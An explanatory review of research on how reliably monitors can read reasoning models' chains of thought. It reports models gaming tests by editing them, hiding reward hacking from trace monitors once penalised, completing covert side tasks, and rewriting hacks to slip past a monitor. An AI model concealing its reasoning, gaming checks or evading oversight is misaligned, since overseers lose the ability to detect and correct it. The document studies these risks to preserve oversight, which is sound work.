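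Larger models scored somewhat higher. Scores fell when models reasoned for longer or had more post-training, the training that follows initial training on text prediction. The score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on math. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

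By September they had risen sharply. OpenAI compared traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-6 Astra complied with the instruction in 60.9 percent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 percent. The increase appeared on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. In AISI's own test, Astra complied 93 percent of the time and Sol 48 percent, but control still weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

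Some instructions change only how a trace looks. Astra could alternate uppercase and lowercase letters throughout a physics calculation, and a reader could still follow the physics. Other instructions change the content. When asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else, Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The question only required recalling a fact, so Astra didn't need to write about it.

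### What changes these measures during training

In its November 2026 study of how models develop, OpenAI examined what affects both measures. No-trace capability improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, the model as it stands after learning to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token_i))

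A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens.

One plausible reason for the connection is that ordinary text often leaves out intermediate steps. If a page gives only the result of "17 × 24 =", a model has to predict 408 without writing any steps, so learning to predict such text well means learning to do the calculation without writing it out.

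draganover collects further evidence that base-model perplexity is strongly correlated with no-trace capability, and argues that all frontier developers should publish the relationship for their own models. A correlation across models can't fully separate perplexity from everything else that improves from one generation to the next. But if lower perplexity does cause the change, developers will find it hard to avoid, because better prediction is the purpose of that stage of training.

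Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, however, can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that could reason without writing may still write its reasoning down. But it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces as they become more capable.

#### The apparent conflict with the March result

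In March, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning lowered controllability, and in November it found that reinforcement learning can raise it. Trace length may explain part of the difference. A trace counts as compliant only if the model follows the instruction throughout, so longer traces have more chances to fail. Suppose a model follows the instruction in 97 percent of its sentences, independently of one another. It has a 74 percent chance of completing a 10-sentence trace without a mistake, but only a 5 percent chance with 100 sentences. If reinforcement learning lengthened its traces from 10 sentences to 100, its score would fall by a factor of about 15, even though it controlled each sentence just as well.

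This calculation shows that length alone could produce a drop as large as the one in the OLMo model, but it doesn't show that length was the cause. In the system card, OpenAI calls length a heavy confounder, so it reports scores by trace length. Astra's advantage at 750 to 1,250 tokens therefore can't come simply from writing shorter traces than Sol.

The type of training probably matters too. The OLMo model trained on math, where following an instruction about lowercase letters earns no reward. A frontier model trains on a much wider range of tasks. Many of them reward following detailed instructions, and that skill may carry over to the reasoning trace. The March result came from a small open model, and the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra involved many changes at once, so neither isolates the effect of reinforcement learning at frontier scale. The two findings are compatible if the effect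 depends on what the model trains on and how long its traces become.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Both measures concern what a model could do. OpenAI's monitorability evaluations instead test what a monitor can learn from the traces a model actually writes, and Astra scored lower on them than Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter, less informative traces, and concludes that Astra seems to have both less need and less tendency to write out its reasoning. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before answering. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol, sometimes nothing, and scored lower on almost every evaluation.

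The gap mostly closed on three evaluations (sabotage, impossible coding tasks and health questions with missing evidence) when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length. Astra writes less than Sol at a given effort setting, so matching the lengths usually means comparing Astra at higher effort with Sol at lower effort. A developer might therefore recover some monitorability by making the model reason for longer, which takes more compute. OpenAI described a similar trade-off in 2025, when it found that a smaller model that thinks longer can be easier to monitor than a larger one that thinks less.

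Even when the traces were long, the gap remained on two evaluations, one about destructive actions and the other testing whether a patient's opinion affects answers to health questions. In both, OpenAI's change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained what looked like an independent reason for them.

The evidence from outside the reasoning trace was more encouraging. On the patient-opinion test, Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than Sol's did. A monitor given only actions and outputs scored higher on Astra than on Sol overall, though OpenAI found that some of this advantage came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. A monitor given everything, including the trace, still generally did worse on Astra.

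*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) also reports this decline in AISI's tests of frontier models before release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected when it warned of this in May 2026. According to AISI's summary, frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling their reasoning traces when asked. In simulated sandboxes, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

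AISI had little time to test Astra, didn't complete its tests of the model as an agent, and makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability. It found that Astra's reasoning was generally understandable, although it was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases.

### When the habit outlasts the need

A more capable model may keep explaining its answers after it no longer needs to. Imitation teaches a model to write out steps whether or not it uses them, and an outcome reward alone does little to remove harmless steps. If training also favors short responses, the unneeded steps may disappear, which could partly explain Astra's shorter traces.

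A monitor can see that an empty trace gives it nothing to read. A full trace that the model no longer needs is harder to recognize, because it can look exactly like the trace of an earlier model that did need it. Someone who had tested the earlier model and found that its answers depended on its written steps could easily assume the same of its successor.

Evidence that a model needs its written reasoning therefore applies only to that model and that kind of task. A developer who relies on such evidence has to repeat the comparison with and without written reasoning for each new model. Once a model has learned to do a task in a single pass, more training on explanations can keep it writing them, but can't make the task hard again. On those tasks, the accuracy of the explanation depends on what training has taught the model to write.

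## Rewarding or penalizing what the trace says

A developer who wants better traces can reward sound steps or penalize signs of a plan to cheat. These two methods have produced very different results in experiments.

### Grading each step

Researchers call feedback on individual steps process supervision. Its main appeal is that it assigns credit more precisely than an outcome reward does. In one of the earlier attempts at 17 × 24, the model got 17 × 20 right and 17 × 4 wrong, and the outcome reward made both lines less probable. A grader that checks each line would penalize only the wrong one.

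Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. They asked people to mark the first step with a major mistake in each of about 1,560 solutions, then trained a reward model to predict whether the steps so far were correct. During reinforcement learning, the main model generated 96 versions of each step, the reward model picked the best one, and they trained the main model on the resulting solutions.

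The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In every row of this table, a reward model also helped choose the final solution from 96 candidates:

| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from a model trained to predict right answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
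| Human-written solutions, then reward for correct steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human-written solutions only, with a step grader choosing the final solution | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Process supervision improved the steps much more than the answers. However, the model in the last row was trained without reinforcement learning, and its traces were about as accurate as those in the row above. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from imitating human solutions and choosing well among candidates, rather than from rewarding steps. The reward model in the second row was trained without step labels, yet surprisingly its scores agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with whether the final answer was right.

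In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels on steps in 75,000 solutions to competition math problems. Their reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied them to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08. When this model chose among many candidate solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2 percent of the test problems. On recent math and science exams, it scored 72.9 percent, while a reward model trained only on final answers scored 63.8 percent.

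Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is also safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse instead of using outcomes as a proxy. They called the higher scores a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also worked better. But they used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions, and didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. The experiment therefore couldn't show how traces change when a model is trained to satisfy the grader.

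A model under that pressure may learn to get high scores without reasoning better. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a step grader's scores can exploit its systematic flaws. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) avoids a learned grader by having a program extract claims from a structured trace and check them against rules or a solver. The reward is a weighted average of the results:

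R = Σ_k w_k r_k

Here r_k is the score for claim k, from 0 to 1, and the weights w_k add up to 1. If three of four equally weighted claims are correct and the fourth is wrong, the reward is 0.75.

Even a perfect check of this kind tests only whether a claim is true, not whether the model used it. A model that copies 408 from an answer key and adds valid arithmetic would get full marks. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives some evidence that this matters in practice. Its researchers cut traces short at steps they had classified as confabulated and at comparison steps from the same traces. Cutting at a confabulated step left the answer as good or better more often than cutting at a comparison step, which suggests that the model had already settled on its answer. A step grader could reward fluent confabulated steps as much as the steps that determined the answer.

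### Penalizing signs of cheating

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested what happens when a trace reward targets misbehavior instead of mistakes. The researchers first monitored one of OpenAI's most advanced models while it trained on coding tasks. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it found two ways to get the reward without doing the work. Both methods spread to nearly every training environment.

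The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, instructed to look for cheating. It caught 95 percent of the cases involving these two hacks when it could read the traces as well as the actions, and 60 percent when it could see only the actions and outputs. The plan was often explicit in the traces, so a monitor could recognize cheating that was hard to spot in the code. The researchers used these findings to fix the environments, and the hacks quickly became rare.

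Because the monitor was so good at finding cheating, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced model to test whether penalizing what the monitor found would stop the cheating. They gave the model small programs with failing tests and rewarded it when all the tests passed. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. They could then measure cheating easily by restoring the original tests. If the program had passed the edited tests but failed the originals, the model had cheated.

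With no penalty on its trace, the model cheated more and more as training went on. The trace openly described the cheating, and halfway through training, a monitor that read only the trace caught nearly every case.

The researchers then trained another copy that earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor didn't flag the trace. Early in training, this copy produced more real solutions than the unpenalized copy and cheated no more often. At the end, it was still producing more real solutions, and it cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught had fallen almost to zero. Its traces read like ordinary work on the problem. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking.

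The penalty can produce this result without any plan to deceive. Consider 100 attempts at a hard task, with made-up numbers:

| Attempt | Number | Rewarded without the monitor | Rewarded with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, and the trace shows it | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Cheats, and the trace doesn't show it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Solves the task | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fails | 30 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the monitor catches 60 of 64 cheats, or 94 percent. But 4 of the 10 attempts that still earn a reward are cheats, and training makes those cheats more likely along with the honest solutions. As the open cheats disappear, the monitor catches a smaller share of the remaining ones, even though the monitor itself has not changed.

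Baker and colleagues also tried the monitor as a filter after training, letting a model submit up to 32 solutions until the monitor accepted one. The monitor often rejected all 32 from the unpenalized copy taken midway through training, so a developer would at least know that something was wrong. The penalized copy could always produce an accepted solution, but from about a quarter of the way through training, more and more of those accepted solutions were cheats.

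In the experiment, the researchers could have stopped training before that point because they had an independent measure of cheating. Developers usually don't have one for complex tasks, so they would see fewer alarms and better results, just as they would if the penalty had worked.

The setup made obfuscation easier than it would be in some real systems. The monitor used for the penalty had access only to the trace, not to the model's actions, and Baker and colleagues say cheating this simple could succeed only because of that limit. More complicated cheating might also require written planning, which is harder to hide from a monitor. They expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without a readable trace.

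### Aligned, orthogonal or in conflict

The difference between rewarding correct steps and penalizing signs of cheating suggests that the effect of a trace reward depends on what else training rewards. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a framework in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*. They divide the total reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the trace:

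R = R_output + R_trace

The output and trace rewards are aligned if the reasoning that helps the model earn the output reward also earns the trace reward, in conflict if that reasoning lowers the trace reward, and orthogonal if it has no effect on the trace reward. The framework predicts that aligned rewards improve monitorability, orthogonal rewards have no effect on it, and conflicting rewards reduce it.

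One of their tasks is to track a coin through a series of flips. For example, the coin starts heads up, Ana flips it, Ben leaves it alone, and Chloe and Dan each flip it, so it ends tails up. A model can work this out by writing down which side is up after each turn.

Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that a right answer earns 1 point. The model is right 95 percent of the time if it tracks the coin in its trace and 50 percent of the time if it guesses. A developer could add any of three trace rewards, each worth half a point:

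| Trace reward | Average reward for tracking openly | Average reward for guessing | Advantage of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| Bonus for stating the side after each turn (aligned) | 1.45 | 0.50 | +0.95 |
| Bonus for writing in lowercase (orthogonal) | 1.45 | 1.00 | +0.45 |
| Penalty for stating the side (in conflict) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

Under the penalty, the model does slightly better by guessing than by tracking the coin openly. It would do better still, earning 0.95, if its trace tracked the coin in a way the penalty didn't detect. A smaller penalty of 0.1 would raise the reward for open tracking to 0.85, well above guessing, but undetected tracking would still earn more.

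Kaufmann and colleagues trained models in two environments and found that conflicting rewards reduced monitorability and were harder to optimize. The coin example suggests why optimization is harder, since a model can easily find open tracking or guessing but may rarely produce a trace that earns both rewards.

That difficulty gives developers some protection, and they may notice the conflict when a model can't earn both rewards. But Baker and colleagues' model learned to pass the tests without the monitor flagging it. Doing so may also be easier for newer models, because some have become much better at controlling what their traces contain.

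### Why earlier studies disagreed

The framework helps explain why process supervision looked safe in 2022 and 2023 and risky in 2025. On a word problem, correct steps usually help a model reach the correct answer, so the rewards for steps and answers are aligned. In the coding tasks, the model earned the output reward by editing the tests but lost it if it wrote about doing so. DeepSeek's bonus for keeping to one language was close to orthogonal, although the small loss of accuracy suggests it conflicted slightly with what R1 would otherwise have written.

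Length penalties are harder to classify. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that these penalties would reduce monitorability and, according to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, confirmed this in toy tasks that penalized traces above a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues had earlier found no consistent effect from penalizing word count. The results may differ because a length penalty conflicts with the output reward only when it removes steps the model needs.

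*Efficient Reasoning Training* tested three kinds of length pressure on three open models. One cut off any response that exceeded a limit, one asked for a specific length in the prompt, and one rewarded responses that were shorter than others to the same question. The researchers trained the models on competition math and then tested their traces on other tasks.

Shortening the traces usually reduced monitorability only slightly. When a user's known opinions influenced a model's advice, a monitor could still tell from traces up to 70 percent shorter, and the monitorability score never fell by more than 0.08. The loss was usually small too on medical questions with a misleading remark about what colleagues believed or what doctors usually diagnose, but it exceeded 0.2 in all three models when the requested length was only 512 tokens. Some of the shortened traces left out the remark, and others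 mentioned it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had supposedly reached by itself.

The study measured faithfulness by having other models predict the trained model's answers to related questions, with and without its trace. The faithfulness score is the share of their errors that the trace removes, so a trace that raises their accuracy from 70 to 79 percent scores 30 percent. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings.

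Most of the fall came from models giving less consistent answers. One model originally predicted diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a length target, its traces still emphasized glucose but its answers followed glucose less reliably, and its faithfulness score on that task dropped from 76.7 to 11.8 percent.

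### What the framework takes for granted

Developers have to classify how a trace reward relates to the output reward before training, and the right classification can depend on a flaw nobody knows about. A penalty for planning to cheat is aligned with a reward for passing tests if the model can pass only by writing a correct program, but the two conflict if it can also pass by editing the tests. Developers would most like to use the penalty when they suspect a flaw they haven't found, but then they can't tell whether the penalty is safe.

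A single reward can also be aligned on some problems and in conflict on others, so one label for the whole training run would hide the difference. A bonus for valid steps helps on a geometry problem that the model can solve only by working through it. If the model can copy the answer to another problem in the same training set from a leaked file, the bonus encourages it to write valid-looking steps beside the copied answer.

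In the length experiments, the models trained on math problems with no misleading remarks, so nothing in training directly rewarded or penalized mentioning one. Heavy pressure on length still made the influence of such remarks harder to detect on medical questions. Comparing the two rewards in the training environment would not, by itself, have predicted this effect.

The framework also assumes that traces are transparent until a trace reward makes them otherwise. But when Yan and Hewitt trained models on flawed output rewards, the traces rarely revealed the models' hacks, even though nobody had rewarded or penalized the traces. The absence of a conflict therefore makes one cause of unmonitorable traces less of a concern, but it doesn't show that the traces are informative.

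### The case for leaving traces alone

Many researchers conclude that developers should not reward or penalize the trace, and should use it to find out what the model is doing. An ungraded trace can contain intentions that the model would learn not to show in its output. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding traces for being inoffensive, for example, could remove that advantage.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that, all else equal, developers "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice.'" It wants them to avoid training traces for purposes other than improving outputs and actions. It also declines to recommend publishing traces, because developers might then feel pressure to clean them up. Writing for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan make the related argument that traces let people see a model's reasoning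 and that developers must strive to preserve that visibility.

People who hold this view accept that it has a downside, which Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. A developer might have to release a slightly less capable model or pay for longer traces. The Forum gives the example of rejecting an algorithm change that would make the model slightly more capable but its traces much harder to read. Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability declines during training.

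Developers may find this sacrifice harder to accept if their competitors don't make it too. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish measures of monitorability, partly to reassure one another that they are all preserving it. As an example of what is at stake, they cite a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its trace monitor would probably have caught the agents' activity if it had been running. But Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after reporting its lower monitorability, so publishing the measures may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

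A developer can act on what a trace reveals without rewarding or penalizing the trace itself. If it shows that a model is editing tests, the developer can make the tests impossible to edit. Baker and colleagues similarly fixed the flaws they found during the first training run. Such a fix removes the reward for cheating, while a model penalized for its trace can still earn that reward by cheating without mentioning it. Fixing flaws takes more work because each needs its own repair, and for some tasks, a model could exploit any test.

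The policy also works only if laboratories carry it out correctly, and they have sometimes graded traces by accident. Not all researchers think protection is enough. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the output.

### Errors and unwanted reasoning in untouched traces

A trace that nobody grades may be candid but still wrong. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial math problems in which a program can check every step. One problem gives the numbers of animals in a marsh and organs in each animal, then asks for the total number of organs in the marsh. The program checks the arithmetic and whether each step uses the right quantities. Using the number of manatees in place of the number of salivary glands counts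 as a mistake, even if both are 21.

The researchers used only valid traces as training examples and gave the models no reason to conceal anything. On problems like those in training, right answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6 percent of right answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces had correct arithmetic and form, and failed only because they used the wrong quantities. The models were tiny and learned by imitation, so the rate is weak evidence about a frontier model trained on outcomes. But the result shows that a model can give a right answer with an invalid trace even without any pressure to hide something.

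Such errors matter most when someone relies on the steps themselves. Uesato and colleagues give the example of education, where wrong answers are easy to discard but faulty explanations of right answers are much harder to notice. Traces can also contain material that a developer doesn't want anyone to see. Baker and colleagues describe a model that considers in its trace how to make a dangerous chemical, then refuses to explain it to the user.

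Developers who avoid rewarding or penalizing what the trace says may also forgo larger benefits. Korbak and colleagues think process supervision could let developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. They say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment, and warn that an unconditional commitment to preserving traces could rule this out. The Forum likewise allows that future research may favor process supervision even if it makes traces less monitorable.

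This exception is easier to defend for some trace rewards than for others. Rewarding valid proof steps encourages better proofs, and a program can often check the steps. But penalizing a stated intention to cheat encourages the model to stop stating it, so a developer who sees fewer such statements can't tell whether there is less cheating. The evidence so far supports caution about penalizing stated intentions much more strongly than it supports a ban on both practices.

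Developers can also avoid part of this choice by giving readers a different text. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by a separate model, or applying process supervision to only part of the trace. A developer could then correct the explanation that a student or doctor reads while leaving the original reasoning for the monitor. But if one model writes both texts, training on the explanation may change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both.

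## Pressure that reaches the trace by mistake or indirectly

A developer who decides not to train traces can still do so by mistake or indirectly. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that it had accidentally shown traces to graders. Training can also change traces even when every grader works as intended, because the same network writes the trace and the output, and because developers often begin training a new model on an older model's traces.

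### How a grader comes to see the trace

During reinforcement learning, the training software records each attempt at a task as a single long text containing the task, the model's trace, any commands the model ran and its final output. In tasks with many steps, pieces of the trace alternate with the model's actions. The developer has to remove the trace before passing the record to a grader, which may be a program that runs tests or another model with a list of criteria. Different tasks can have different grading code, so a mistake may expose the traces in one group of tasks but not in others.

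The developer intends a reward R(x, y), based on the prompt x and the output y, but computes R(x, r, y), which also includes the trace r. The mistake is harmless if changing r alone never changes the reward. A program that only checks whether the final number is 408 meets this condition, even if it receives the whole trace. A model that judges whether the work was careful probably doesn't, because it might lower the score for a line such as "I'll skip the second check", which means the developer has unintentionally created a trace reward.

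### The exposed episodes at Anthropic

In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reported that an error gave reward code access to the trace in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

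Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 had already disclosed a smaller error in February. It put that exposure at less than 0.01 percent of training episodes, mostly late in training. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Readers would have concluded that almost nothing had affected Opus 4.6's traces during reinforcement learning, but this turned out to be wrong two months later. The card also acknowledges that training for some earlier Claude models could have directly penalized unwanted content in traces. Anthropic did not use those parts of the process for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

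Anthropic doesn't know whether the 8 percent exposure changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without alerting a monitor. Among attempts with long traces, the success rate was about 0 percent for earlier models and about 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's traces on math problems with paraphrases, and its performance didn't drop. Like Lanham and colleagues' rewording test, this can rule out useful information hidden in the exact wording, but it can't detect something the model left out. Neither result isolates the effect of the error, since Mythos Preview differs from earlier models in many other ways.

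The error may have had little effect if the graders checked only task success. For a spreadsheet task, the grading code may have compared the cells with the correct values and ignored everything else, including the trace. The 8 percent figure would then greatly overstate the pressure on the traces. However, Anthropic says that the code with access to traces included preference models in some cases. A preference model scores a response by how much people are expected to like it, and it could easily give a lower score to a trace in which the model admits taking a shortcut. A developer can find out whether the trace affects a given grader's scores by changing only the trace in saved episodes and grading them again.

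An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of what repeated feedback from a grader can do. Researchers had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks that Anthropic's training monitor reliably caught, to make the hacks harder to detect. With one try, the model got none of them below the threshold for a severe warning. With up to 50 tries, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40 percent below the threshold. Anthropic calls the second condition unrealistically adversarial because Anthropic doesn't train against this monitor. An exposed grader gives less detailed feedback, since only a score affects the model's weights, but it can give that feedback over far more than 50 attempts.

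An error as large as this one is easy to find. If the grader sees the trace in 8 percent of episodes, inspecting its exact input in 100 random episodes would reveal at least one exposed trace more than 99.9 percent of the time. At a rate of 0.01 percent, the chance is about 1 percent, so finding small errors requires an automated check.

### A penalty that changed what the trace disclosed

Google has published the clearest evidence that accidental training pressure can change traces. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

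During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the traces, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

To see what these figures mean together, suppose a sample from the start of training contained 100 reward hacks, and that the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent as the features associated with them:

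| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the trace mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the trace doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |

In this example, hacking became more common and silent hacks roughly quadrupled, but a developer who searched the traces for words about hacking would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. The traces still mentioned most of the hacks at the end, whereas Baker and colleagues' deliberate penalty left the monitor catching almost none.

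In a comparable Google run where the grader couldn't see the trace, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This comparison makes the evidence strong because it suggests that the penalty, rather than ordinary training on the same kind of task, caused the decline. However, this is only one pair of small runs. The penalty also targeted the behavior that the traces disclosed, while some of Anthropic's exposed graders may not have reacted to traces at all. Google's result therefore shows what an exposed grader can do, but it can't be used to estimate the damage to Mythos Preview.

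Cheng separately reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored higher on controllability than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Training on traces could have contributed to that score, but this is conjecture.

### OpenAI's search for harm

OpenAI found its own case by building a system that detects when graders can see traces and running it on past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that could see traces scored 1.5 percent of episodes. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with outside researchers, who assessed them in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

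According to the review, OpenAI first tested whether access to the trace had changed the grader's scores. A grader with access agreed with one without it about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. OpenAI also tracked its monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces. All but one of them affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the pressure didn't change the properties that OpenAI measured.

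Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the accident was unlikely to have done substantial damage. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was that a rare but important kind of disclosure could disappear without affecting any of these measurements.

#### How a rare disclosure could vanish

The review describes a hypothetical case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a goal of seeking power in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those. The share of all episodes with a lowered score would be:

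0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

That is 15 episodes in a million. The review gives this as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without its traces changing in any other way.

OpenAI's comparison of graders would not detect this effect, which is only 0.1 percent. Redwood Research suggests that two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3 percent of the time, which would hide even a 1 percent effect. The monitorability score would not detect it either, because the traces would be as informative as before about hints and cheating. Even an evaluation designed to detect the disclosure would need a lot of data. On average, 2,000 traces would contain two disclosures before training and none after it, but even without training, a sample of that size would contain none about 14 percent of the time.

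It is less clear that such weak pressure could teach the model anything. The earlier formula for outcome training gives the push as q(1 − q) times the difference in reward. Here the model writes the disclosure with probability q = 0.001 and only 1.5 percent of episodes count, so the push away from it is about 0.000015 times the lost reward. For a line that the model writes half the time and a grader sees in every episode, the push would be 0.25 times the lost reward, nearly 17,000 times as strong.

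However, frontier training runs are enormous. The reviewer guesses that this one might have involved ten trillion tokens, so 15 in a million would still be 150 million tokens. The reviewer argues that even when the run is scaled down this far, the pressure could exceed the total amount of reinforcement learning in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines. That argument is weakened by its use of the figure that was ten times too high. It also assumes that a slight influence on many episodes has the same effect as a strong influence on proportionally fewer. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but that doesn't mean there is evidence for it.

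OpenAI's deliberate experiments are evidence against the scenario, since most of them affected more samples than the accident did. But they measured other properties, such as how confident the model sounds in its trace. A rare admission may change faster or slower than a general stylistic habit, and the review recommends repeating the experiments with properties closer to the one in question.

A simpler check is to read traces from early in training. If 0.1 percent of them mentioned seeking power, someone who read 3,000 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did. The reviewer thinks OpenAI's staff, or models they use to look for anomalies, may well have read enough to rule this out. The staff told the reviewer that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

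The reviewer estimates a roughly 3 percent chance that the accident suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly concerning. Even if it did, the reviewer expects that the traces would probably still reveal an attempt by the model to do something damaging. But developers would lose an early sign that the model had such goals, which they could have used when deciding how far to trust it or whether to train a successor on its text.

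OpenAI's evidence is good enough to rule out a large, general loss of monitorability, but not a narrow one. By the review's own standard, though, the published evidence would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting only favorable results.

### Spillover from outputs to traces

Fixing the grading code doesn't fully protect the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) showed that penalizing only the output can make a trace less informative, an effect known as spillover. The paper identified two ways this happens.

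One way pressure on the output can reach the trace is through generalization. An update that makes the model less likely to write "I took this from the answer key" in its output can also make it less likely to write that in its trace, because nothing in the update limits the change to text after the trace.

The other is that the output depends on the trace that comes before it. Suppose a model mentions the answer key in half of its traces. When the trace mentions the key, the output does too 80 percent of the time, and when the trace doesn't, the output does so 20 percent of the time. A grader that sees only the output gives 1 point if it contains no mention of the key. Traces that mention the key earn an average of 0.2 points and the others earn 0.8. Using the same formula as before, the push on mentioning the key in the trace is:

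0.5 × 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.15

As in GRPO, the trace's tokens get the same credit as the output's, so training discourages the disclosure in the trace even though the grader never sees the trace.

Drori and colleagues proposed a remedy for each mechanism. The first uses two models, one to write the trace and another to read it and write the output, so that training the second doesn't alter the weights of the first. The second remedy splits the reward. If A_task is the advantage from doing the task well and A_output is the advantage from the output grader, the update becomes:

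∇J = E[A_task Σ_trace ∇log p(token) + (A_task + A_output) Σ_output ∇log p(token)]

The first sum covers the tokens of the trace and the second covers the tokens of the output. The trace still gets credit for helping the model do the task, but the output grader's penalty no longer reaches it directly, so the push of −0.15 in the example disappears. Neither remedy alone blocks both mechanisms. With a split reward, the same weights still produce both texts, so the model can still generalize from one to the other. With two models, the one that writes the trace can still learn to avoid disclosures if its reward includes the output grader's penalty.

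In Drori and colleagues' experiments, the remedies gave a better combination of task performance and monitorability than ordinary training. The experiments show that spillover happens, but not how much to expect in a frontier training run, because they were far smaller.

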